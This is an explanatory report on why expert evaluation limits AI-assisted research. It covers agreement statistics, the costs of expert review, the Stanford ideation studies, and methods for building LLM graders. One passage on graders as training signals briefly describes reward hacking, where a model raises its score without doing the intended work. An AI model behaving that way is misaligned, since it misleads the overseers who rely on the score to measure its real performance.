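# Expert evaluation as the bottleneck in AI-assisted research, and what a reliable automated grader would change

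## How AI-assisted research is organised

AI-assisted research is research in which language models do part of the work that scientists and scholars used to do themselves. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Current models can propose hypotheses, search the literature, write and run code, draft papers and criticise other people's drafts. A research agent is a language model that has tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and chooses its own next action. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems up to June 2026 and sorts their work into eight stages, from idea generation through experiments and writing to peer review and publicity. One system in the survey, The AI Scientist, produced complete papers for roughly $15 each. Another, FARS, finished 100 papers in 228 hours. According to the survey,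 fully automated systems had not yet consistently reached the standard of the major conferences and journals.

### Four steps

Most of the eight stages follow the same process. A model generates candidates, which may be ideas, critiques, drafts or experiments. A person or an automated system assesses them, and people or agents develop the best ones into finished work.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for new uses of old drugs with Google's Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating agents that writes research hypotheses. The system started from a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. It generated hypotheses and ranked them in a tournament, in which a language model compares candidates with one another and each candidate's wins and losses determine its rating, as in chess. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a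 blood cancer, oncologists then read the thirty top-ranked candidates, and five drugs were tested in the laboratory. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues describe the experiments as a viability check, which is a very early step in developing a treatment.

Assessment in this case had three stages. The machine ranking covered every candidate at little cost, the oncologists reviewed thirty, and the laboratory tested five.

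In mathematics, a single layer of evaluation can be enough. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of computer programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which an automatic evaluator scores every program and a language model alters some of the better ones. The evaluator then scores the altered programs, and the best become the parents of the next round. No person reads anything between rounds. Assessment takes computer time, which grows in proportion to the number of calls to the model.

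### The slowest step

Each step works on the output of the previous one, so the slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose a model generates 1,000 ideas a week, reviewers can assess 20 of them, one idea in twenty deserves development, and the laboratory can develop three a week. The group then develops one idea a week. Generating 10,000 ideas would not change that, but doubling the number of reviewers would raise it to two. Once reviewers can assess 60 ideas a week, the laboratory is at capacity, and adding more reviewers does not increase the number developed.

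The group could also reach two a week by improving the ideas. If one in ten deserved development, the same reviewers would find twice as many. Generation therefore still matters even where assessment is the slowest step. Better candidates would help this group as much as more reviewers would, while more candidates of the same quality would not help at all.

The mathematician Terence Tao claimed in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Terence Tao*) that assessment has become the slowest step in much of research. "AI has driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", he said, and the bottleneck has moved to verifying and evaluating the results. Scientists can reach a consensus on a single paper by debating it for a few years, Tao said, but they cannot do this for a thousand papers a day, and many journals already report a flood of AI-generated submissions. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and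 colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that assessing research ideas still depends on scarce and highly specialised experts. Kong and colleagues find that, at every stage of research they survey, models produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems and found that the builders of 83% had released their code. Only 38% of the systems had published random seeds or logs, which an outsider needs to reproduce a run, and only 38% had any reported method of checking that a result was new. Ding and colleagues treat the figures as indicative, partly because their two raters agreed less well on novelty checks than on released files.

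These accounts don't establish that evaluation is the bottleneck, because none of them compares how long each step takes. A surge in submissions shows that reviewers have too much to read, but not that good ideas are going unrecognised. If nearly all the extra submissions are poor, good ideas are still scarce, and faster reviewing would mostly produce faster rejections. Kong and colleagues report that models remain weak at producing genuinely novel ideas. Laboratory work is another constraint in the Co-Scientist study, where Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale experimental validation infeasible because experiments take so much time and money. Better evaluation of hypotheses would leave fewer to test, but it would not speed up the experiments.

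### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and conceptual questions

Some research tasks are harder to assess than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem is the standard example. If the author writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program checks every step without relying on anyone's judgement.

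With such a check, more attempts give better results. MLE-bench is a set of 75 old data-science competitions with hidden test data. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts, at least one reached it 34.1% of the time. That gain is useful only if someone can identify the successful attempt, which the hidden test data make possible here.

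It is easy to check whether a program runs, but that doesn't show whether it does the right analysis, which is a less clear-cut question. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one configuration of Anthropic's model Claude wrote programs that ran without error 92.2% of the time but did the task correctly only 32.4% of the time, even with the best of three attempts counted.

A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ about the result. Judging a research proposal is a good example, because reviewers must do it before there are any experimental results, though running the experiment may later give a partial answer. Zhang and colleagues separate an idea's novelty from its feasibility and its value, and two reviewers may agree that an idea is new but disagree about whether it is worth trying. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise"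 for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong rather than just variable. Averaging the judgements of more reviewers does not correct these errors, because the reviewers share them.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question roughly as one that has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most of philosophy qualifies, as do parts of more technical subjects such as the theory of voting. For example, which requirements a voting rule ought to meet is a conceptual question, although a proof can settle whether a given list of requirements contradicts itself.

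Cooper and colleagues argue that assessment is still possible here because arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Their example is an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. The objection is that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that this objection has almost no force against someone who has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that their premise is hard to justify theoretically. They point instead to philosophy textbooks, which mostly teach arguments, and to the many arguments that both sides of a dispute regard as important.

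### Measuring agreement with experts

An automated grader is any system that scores a piece of work without a person reading it. The most common kind is the LLM judge, a large language model instructed to score or compare outputs. On tasks with clear correct answers, researchers can test a grader against those answers. On other tasks, they usually test how closely it agrees with expert ratings, which are scores from people qualified in the subject. Three measures of agreement are common. To see how they differ, suppose an expert and two graders, P and Q, rate five research ideas from 1 to 10.

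| Idea | Expert | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Grader P matches the expert on the two best ideas but puts the three weakest in reverse order. Grader Q makes the same mistake and also scores every idea two points higher.

Correlation (here Pearson's, the most common version) measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation starts by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings, so the expert's become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and P's become 0, −1, −2, 1 and 2. Multiplying the two numbers for each idea and adding the products gives 6. The largest total possible with ratings this spread out is 10, so the correlation is 0.6. Subtracting Q's average removes the effect of its generous ratings, so Q's correlation is also 0.6.

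Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the same item as the expert. Five ideas make ten pairs. Both graders get three pairs wrong (A against B, A against C and B against C) and the other seven right, so each scores 70%.

Krippendorff's alpha does register the generosity. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a measure of agreement among any observers, judges or instruments that rate the same items. The formula is

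α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement actually observed and D_e is the disagreement to expect by chance. For numerical ratings, disagreement means the squared difference. P differs from the expert by two points on A and on C, so the squared differences are 4, 0, 4, 0 and 0, and D_o is their average, 1.6. For D_e, pool all ten ratings and take the average squared difference between any two of them, which is 4.44. Alpha is then 1 − 1.6/4.44, or 0.64. For Q the two quantities are 5.6 and 6.67, and alpha drops to 0.16.

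| Measure | Grader P | Grader Q | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |

The right measure depends on the task. Q is as good as P for picking the best two ideas, but much worse for accepting every idea that scores 5 or more, because it would accept A, D and E when the expert would accept only E. Social scientists commonly require an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, so even P is slightly below the usual standard.

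The chance values are averages over many items, and with few items a grader can score well above them by luck. Five ideas can be ordered in 120 ways, and 29 of those orders get seven or more pairs right. A grader that ordered the ideas at random would therefore do at least as well as P about one time in four.

Pairwise scores can also be weighted, which changes the score expected from chance. Cooper and colleagues weight each wrong pair by the gap between the expert's two scores, so misordering a superb critique and a dreadful one counts more than misordering two middling ones. They divide the total by the number of pairs. P's three mistakes have gaps of 1, 2 and 1, so its error is 0.4, compared with an average of 1.0 for random guessing. On Cooper and colleagues' own material, which was rated from 0 to 1, random judging had an error of 0.173, so an error of 0.15 there is close to guessing.

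A perfect score is not always achievable. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) score models from 0, for random guessing, to 100, for a perfect match with the human ratings. On their test of how well models rate arguments, which Epoch AI says is scored as a correlation, they expect even an ideal judge to reach only about 85, because the human ratings contain noise that no judge could predict.

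### What a grader is for

The most obvious use of a grader is to filter outputs, as the Co-Scientist tournament did when it selected the thirty hypotheses that the oncologists would read. A filter has to be accurate on individual items, because if a good hypothesis ranks thirty-first, nobody reads it or discovers the mistake.

Comparing models or prompts tolerates more grading error, because only average scores matter. Suppose that one model wrote ideas A, B and C and another wrote D and E. Grader P gives the first model an average of 2 and the second 4.5, exactly as the expert does, although it ranks the first model's ideas in reverse order. Real graders show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite work on long scientific answers in which graders agreed well with experts about whole systems but less well about individual answers. Graders are already used for such comparisons. *Conceptual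 reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, from the group behind the rated arguments, reports that LLM judges sped up the group's search for prompts that make models write better critiques.

Averages can still mislead if a grader favours one system's style. Gottweis and colleagues had four language models rank Co-Scientist's output against that of three other systems, and all four ranked it first. Human experts who compared the systems on 11 research goals also preferred Co-Scientist, but only slightly. Its mean rank was 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected if they had no preference.

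The remaining use of a grader is as a training signal. Its score becomes the reward, and training adjusts the model to score higher. A reward model is a grader built for this purpose from human ratings or preferences. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge trained on expert ratings as a step towards this use, and its authors expect the main difficulty to be reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Mistakes matter more in training than in filtering, because they affect everything the model writes afterwards rather than a single idea. A model trained on grader P's scores would learn to prefer ideas like A to ideas like C, although the expert thinks C is better.

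## What expert assessment costs

Developers use expert ratings to test LLM judges and train reward models, so anyone who wants an automated grader has to pay for expert assessment first. The cost depends mainly on how long each judgement takes and how many are needed for a dependable answer.

### From recruitment to a score

Expert assessment starts with finding qualified people. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) needed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They advertised in an online group of 1,426 NLP researchers, on Twitter and at a conference, where they wore T-shirts with a sign-up link. They accepted only people who had published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) screened CVs and held one-to-one interviews to find 47 experts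 for *EuroExec*, which tested language models on business decisions.

A qualified reviewer may still be the wrong person for a particular item. Si and colleagues let each reviewer choose two of seven topics, then assigned ideas at random within those topics, excluding the reviewer's own ideas and any from the same institution. *Ideation Arena* (2026) similarly used the stated expertise of 105 researchers to match them to ideas.

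Reading time varies with the material. A short philosophical critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, according to Cooper and colleagues. Reviewers in the 2024 study averaged 32 minutes on a research proposal of about 1,000 words. Arnal and colleagues' experts needed about five hours to grade six long answers to one business question.

Reviewers spend part of each review checking the literature to judge whether an idea is new. In 80 of the 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to show that the proposed method was not novel. The reviewers also had to give five scores from 1 to 10 (for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality) and write a reason for each.

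Discussing disagreements also takes expert time. Cooper and colleagues ask raters whose scores differ widely to discuss them, and a rater who has missed something, such as a possible reading of the text, can add a revised score. These discussions took seven or eight hours for one set of about 50 arguments. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also makes the raters less independent. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a collection of 1,600 news summaries that three experts rated twice, the second time with access to one another's first scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from corrected errors and some from conformity, and alpha alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

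### The arithmetic of a single comparison

Suppose a team wants to know which of ten prompts makes a model write the best critiques. The team generates 100 outputs with each prompt, and one expert spends ten minutes on each output. That takes 10 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours, just over four working weeks. A second rater would bring the total to 333 hours. If the outputs were research proposals that took 32 minutes each, a single rater would need 533 hours. At the $25 per review that Si and colleagues paid, those 1,000 reviews would cost $25,000.

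Rating fewer outputs takes less expert time but gives a less precise result. Individual scores in the 2024 study had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of about 1.8 points. With 100 ratings per prompt, the average scores of two prompts therefore have to differ by about half a point to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. With 25 ratings per prompt, they have to differ by a full point. Arnal and colleagues resampled their own results and found that about 100 questions were enough to rank six models reliably. With two experts per question and five hours per expert, rating the answers to 100 questions still takes 1,000 hours.

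A sensible team could save 40% of the labour by rating 20 outputs from each prompt, dropping the five worst prompts and finishing only the rest. This would take 100 hours and 600 ratings instead of 1,000. There is some risk of dropping the best prompt early, but the saving is large.

The larger difficulty is that the team has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes models, because the prompt that works best with one model may not work best with the next. Doing this for three models takes 500 hours. Old ratings are also hard to extend to new models. Arnal and colleagues spent more than 4,000 expert hours on 413 questions and six models, and they warn that adding newer models will become infeasible without repeating the whole study, because they will lose access to the original experts. A new panel might be stricter or more lenient, so its scores would not be directly comparable with the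 old ones.

### Reviewing ideas that nobody has tried

The 2024 study by Si and colleagues shows what a careful expert comparison involves. Forty-nine researchers each chose a topic and wrote one research idea about new ways of prompting language models. They had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas. For every human idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The study's first author picked a third set of ideas by hand from the agent's output.

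A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the writing would not reveal which came from AI. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing their origin. The study involved 104 people, including 24 who both wrote and reviewed ideas.

The AI ideas that the agent selected itself scored 5.64 for novelty, and the human ideas scored 4.84. The 0.8-point gap is a little under half a standard deviation of the individual scores. The novelty result held whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The hand-picked AI ideas scored slightly higher for novelty, at 5.81. The agent's selection scored about the same as the human ideas for overall quality (4.85 against 4.68), and its slightly lower feasibility score could have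 been due to chance.

The study compares a machine's selected output with what were probably fairly ordinary ideas from good researchers. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The reviewers also disagreed often. To measure this, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers agreed 66.0% of the time in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% on papers about language models at ICLR 2024. Reviewers at both of these large AI conferences read finished papers with results.

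Despite this much disagreement, the study could detect a difference in average novelty because each average pooled more than 100 reviews. Choosing a single idea to fund is much harder, because a funder with two or three reviews of each proposal would be choosing largely by which reviewers each proposal happened to get.

### Carrying the ideas out

A reviewer of a research proposal has to guess whether the idea will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested ideas by paying researchers to carry them out. They enrolled 66 people and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics, without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. Forty-three finished within the three months allowed, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons, and one because the idea was too vague to carry out.

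The 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each implementing the ideas and were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and each submitted code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews. Each review paid $50 and took about 53 minutes. The table compares the average scores of the 43 ideas in the two studies.

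| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: result | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost about one point for novelty and almost two on each of the other measures. The human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and changed little on the other measures. The AI ideas' drop was larger on all four measures, and the difference was statistically significant each time. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly when each idea counted as one data point, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

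Chance may explain part of the fall. The AI ideas in this sample had scored higher as proposals than the full set of the agent's ideas did in 2024, and unusually high scores from noisy reviewers tend to drop on a second measurement. Starting from the 2024 averages for all ideas, the overall score still falls by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.7 for human ones, which is a smaller gap in the same direction.

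Changes to the plans explain little of it. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, such as swapping a dataset or, in one case, removing one that did not exist. To save time and money, they replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation in six AI ideas, but excluding those six does not change the result. Si and colleagues put more weight on what the reviewers could see. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work and scored it on that basis. When they had the results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with simpler methods and high computing costs.

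Proposal scores also did little to predict which projects would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. These figures are imprecise. With only 19 human ideas, the data are consistent with a correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Noise in both sets of reviews also pushes such correlations towards zero, so proposal scores may still carry some information about results.

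Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a related weakness in judging ideas by their text. They took 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up related papers did not prevent this. Some rewrites might have worked better, but the judge had no evidence that they would.

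The two Stanford studies show how much each kind of verdict costs. The 2024 reviews covered 130 distinct ideas, because the agent had also chosen 17 of the hand-picked ideas.

| Per idea | Verdict on the proposal | Verdict on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Reviewers' time | 1.2 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Time to carry out the idea | none | 103 hours |
| Payments | about $57 | about $2,870, plus computing |

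An expert can judge a research proposal in about an hour, but the verdict is unreliable. Judging the result instead requires someone to spend weeks doing the work first, and the verdict still covers only one attempt by one researcher, who might have carried out a good idea badly.

Reading and scoring took less than 4% of the hours in the 2025 study, so replacing the reviewers of finished projects with an automated grader would have saved very little time. A grader that could predict a project's result from its proposal would have made most of the remaining hours unnecessary. Si and colleagues suggest training such a predictor on the known outcomes of past research.

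### The ceiling that rater noise sets

Disagreement between experts also complicates the testing of graders. If two experts rate the same 72 research ideas and their scores correlate at 0.57, a grader can correlate with each expert more strongly than that, even though 0.57 may seem like the limit. This is possible because the errors of both experts affect the correlation between them, while a perfect grader would add no errors of its own when compared with either expert.

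To see how much difference this makes, suppose that each expert's score is the idea's true quality plus a random error. Let V be the variance of quality across the ideas (the variance is the square of the standard deviation) and E the variance of the errors. Assume that E is the same for both experts and that their errors are independent of each other and of quality. The only thing the two sets of scores share is quality, so the correlation between the experts is

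r = V / (V + E)

A perfect grader reports quality itself, without error. It also shares V with the expert, but its own scores have variance V rather than V + E. Its correlation with one expert is

V / √(V × (V + E)) = √(V / (V + E)) = √r

If two experts' scores correlate at 0.57, a perfect grader's scores would correlate with either expert's at 0.75. A grader that reaches 0.57 agrees with an expert as well as a second expert does, but it could still improve considerably.

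In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) derives the same limit for programs that mark essays and checks it on simulated essays with known true scores. At the highest level of noise, agreement between two simulated raters was 0.48 on the field's usual scale, while agreement between the true scores and the raters' average was 0.80.

Averaging several experts' ratings raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. The average of k ratings has an error variance of E/k, and replacing E with E/k in the formula gives the figures below for experts whose ratings correlate at 0.57.

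| Experts in the average | Correlation of one further expert with the average | Correlation of a perfect grader with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

A grader's correlation with expert scores is hard to interpret without knowing how many experts' scores were averaged. A correlation of 0.67 with a single expert is higher than a second expert would achieve, but the same correlation with the average of three experts is only as good as a fourth expert's.

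Real raters can behave much as the formula predicts. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses 80 trained raters' scores for the fluency of second-language speakers. A single rater's reliability was about 0.37, from which the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average of all 80. The measured correlation was 0.62. A perfect grader could reach a correlation of 0.99 with the same average.

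More specific grading criteria can also reduce the noise. In Arnal and colleagues' study, two experts' scores for the same answer correlated at 0.29 when they graded general qualities such as reasoning and communication, and at 0.52 when they checked it against a list of points that a good answer should contain. The corresponding ceilings for a grader are 0.54 and 0.72. However, an expert has to write a checklist for each question and may leave out strengths that they did not foresee.

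### When the assumptions fail

The square-root rule depends on its assumptions, and *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal ceiling. If one expert is more careful than the other, a perfect grader will correlate better with the careful one. The product of the two ceilings is r, so if r is 0.57, they might be 0.90 and 0.63. The estimate of r is also uncertain. With one pair of experts and 72 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.7, so the square-root rule gives a ceiling between roughly 0.62 and 0.84.

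Errors that experts share cause more trouble than independent ones. Suppose that both experts overrate proposals that sound technical. This bias raises the correlation between their scores without making either expert more accurate. If true quality accounts for 40% of the variance in each expert's scores, the shared bias for 17% and independent errors for the rest, the two experts' scores correlate at 0.57. A grader that reported true quality would correlate with either expert at √0.40, or 0.63, while a grader that also reproduced the shared bias could reach 0.75. A developer who chose the grader that agreed more with the experts would choose the biased one.

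The Stanford studies suggest that this is a practical concern. In 2024, reviewers disagreed about individual ideas but overall rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones. In the follow-up, that lead disappeared once other researchers had done the experiments.

Hiring many cheap raters and averaging their scores helps only if they judge the same thing as the experts. Narayanan compared one LLM judge with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), both of which had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04.

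One crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, and the panel's average was about as reliable as the experts'. But the experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article was being summarised. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did.

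Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the panels followed different procedures, since only the experts saw one another's scores. Still, a developer who hired only the crowdworkers to save money would have found that they scored consistently and that the judge seemed useless. The crowdworkers' consistency would have given the developer no reason to suspect a problem.

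## How automated graders are built

Suppose a researcher proposes to reduce a language model's false statements by having it answer each question in five languages and keeping the answer it gives in most of them. The proposal is two pages long, and nobody has run the experiment. There are at least six ways to build a grader for this proposal, and they differ mainly in what information the grader has and how it turns that into a score.

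### One prompt, one score

The simplest grader is a single request to a language model. The prompt contains an instruction, a description of what each score means and the text of the proposal. The model returns a number, say 7 out of 10, and usually a short justification. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the method to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023.

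Such a judge has only the information it learned in training, so it will probably rate the five-language method as new even if someone published it last month. It also has no other proposals to compare this one with, so the difference between a 6 and a 7 depends on how the model happens to apply the scale. A judge that does well on one task may also do poorly on another. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at predicting human preferences on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong.

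More elaborate prompting often makes things worse. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared the single prompt with four alternatives:

- A model rewrites the rubric in more detail before grading.
- The grader checks a list of items one at a time and adds up the points.
- A model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
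- Software tunes the prompt automatically to reduce its error on synthetic examples.

They tested these methods with five models, the newest from April 2025, on four kinds of material that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the scale. The third row combines the second and third alternatives because each set of material suited only one of them.

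| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| Rubric split into parts | 13.6 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 23.5 |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |
| Non-expert people | 15.9 | 18.7 | – | – |

The single prompt did best on three of the four and trailed on the essays by a tiny margin, well within chance. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely. Smaller models were an exception on the biology answers, where checking one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

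The comparison with people was a small pilot. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded all the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. They calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.5 points on essays and 8 on biology.

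The difference in cost is much clearer. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for $0.19, while one human assistant took five hours and cost $300. Even at a crowdwork rate of $16 an hour, the person would cost about 400 times as much as the model. These figures leave out the cost of the expert scores a developer needs to check whether the grader works. They also come from tasks with an established scoring guide, which most research proposals lack.

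### Splitting the rubric into a tree

A developer can also replace the overall score with many small yes-or-no questions, grouped into weighted branches. For the five-language proposal, a novelty branch with a weight of 2 might cover whether the text names the closest earlier method and whether it explains how the proposal differs. A design branch with a weight of 3 might cover whether the experiment has a single-language comparison, uses questions with known answers and allows for the extra computing time. A cost branch with a weight of 1 might cover whether the team can afford the experiment. If the proposal passes one of the two novelty questions, two of the three design questions and the cost question, its score is (2 × 50% + 3 × 67% + 1 × 100%) / 6, or 67%.

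*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, applies this method to a much larger task. An AI agent receives a published machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results without using the authors' code. The rubrics for 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements, from 69 for the simplest paper to 1,963 for the most complicated. Each requirement concerns whether the code implements the right method, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. After running the agent's code on a fresh machine, the benchmark's software gives an LLM judge one requirement at a time, along with the paper and the most relevant files. The judge passes or fails each requirement, and the software combines the weighted results up the rubric's tree into one score.

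To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand. They measured the judge's agreement with their grades using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are genuine) with the share of genuine passes that the judge finds. Random marking scored 0.49.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
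| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | taken as correct | $1,200 |

The human cost estimate assumes 12 hours of work at a hypothetical $100 an hour. The study treats the human grades as correct, so it doesn't measure how often a second expert would have disagreed. The o3-mini judge scored 0.94 at checking whether results matched, but only 0.72 at checking whether the code implemented the right method, which requires more interpretation.

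The saving also depends on reusing the rubric. Each rubric took many tens of hours to write, with help from an author of the original paper. That is at least as long as an expert needs to grade one attempt, so a rubric saves labour only when there are many attempts at the same task. Research proposals are usually all different, so a developer must either write a new rubric for each one or use a generic rubric that fits none of them very well. Writing a rubric for each task may improve accuracy. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a judge with task-specific rubrics matched human rankings better than one with the same prompt for every task.

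Proposals also lack a model answer, which may matter more than the list of criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six cheap judges grade exam answers. Agreement among the judges was 0.88 with the full rubric, 0.89 with only the official answer, and 0.63 with neither, on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Their scores also rose by 7% of full marks when they had neither. Lin had no human grades for these answers, so the experiment measured the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

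A grader using a rubric can also miss the point of a criticism. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested AI agents on open scientific problems, and rubric grading matched experts on all 41 judgements of whether a submission had met a scientist's stated direction. But when one expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, the automated judge gave the paper credit for engaging with the literature because it included the comparisons.

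### Comparing proposals in pairs

Absolute scores vary with the judge. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two judges graded the same 989 research reports, and one scored them 8 points lower on average. The judges still ranked the agents that wrote the reports in nearly the same order. It therefore makes sense for a developer who only needs a ranking to put two proposals in the prompt and ask which is better.

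The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these verdicts into a ranking. It gives each proposal i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two proposals of equal strength each win half the time, and a proposal that is stronger by 1.1 wins 75% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. The model can also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2.2, so A should beat C 90% of the time.

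Comparing every pair among 100 proposals takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Fewer may be enough, depending on how close the proposals are. If each proposal is compared m times with others of similar strength, the standard error of the gap between two proposals is roughly √(8/m). A gap should be at least twice its standard error before anyone relies on it. If one proposal would beat the other 75% of the time, this takes about 27 comparisons per proposal, or 1,350 in total, since each comparison involves two proposals. If it would win 60% of the time, this takes about 195 per proposal, or 9,750 in total.

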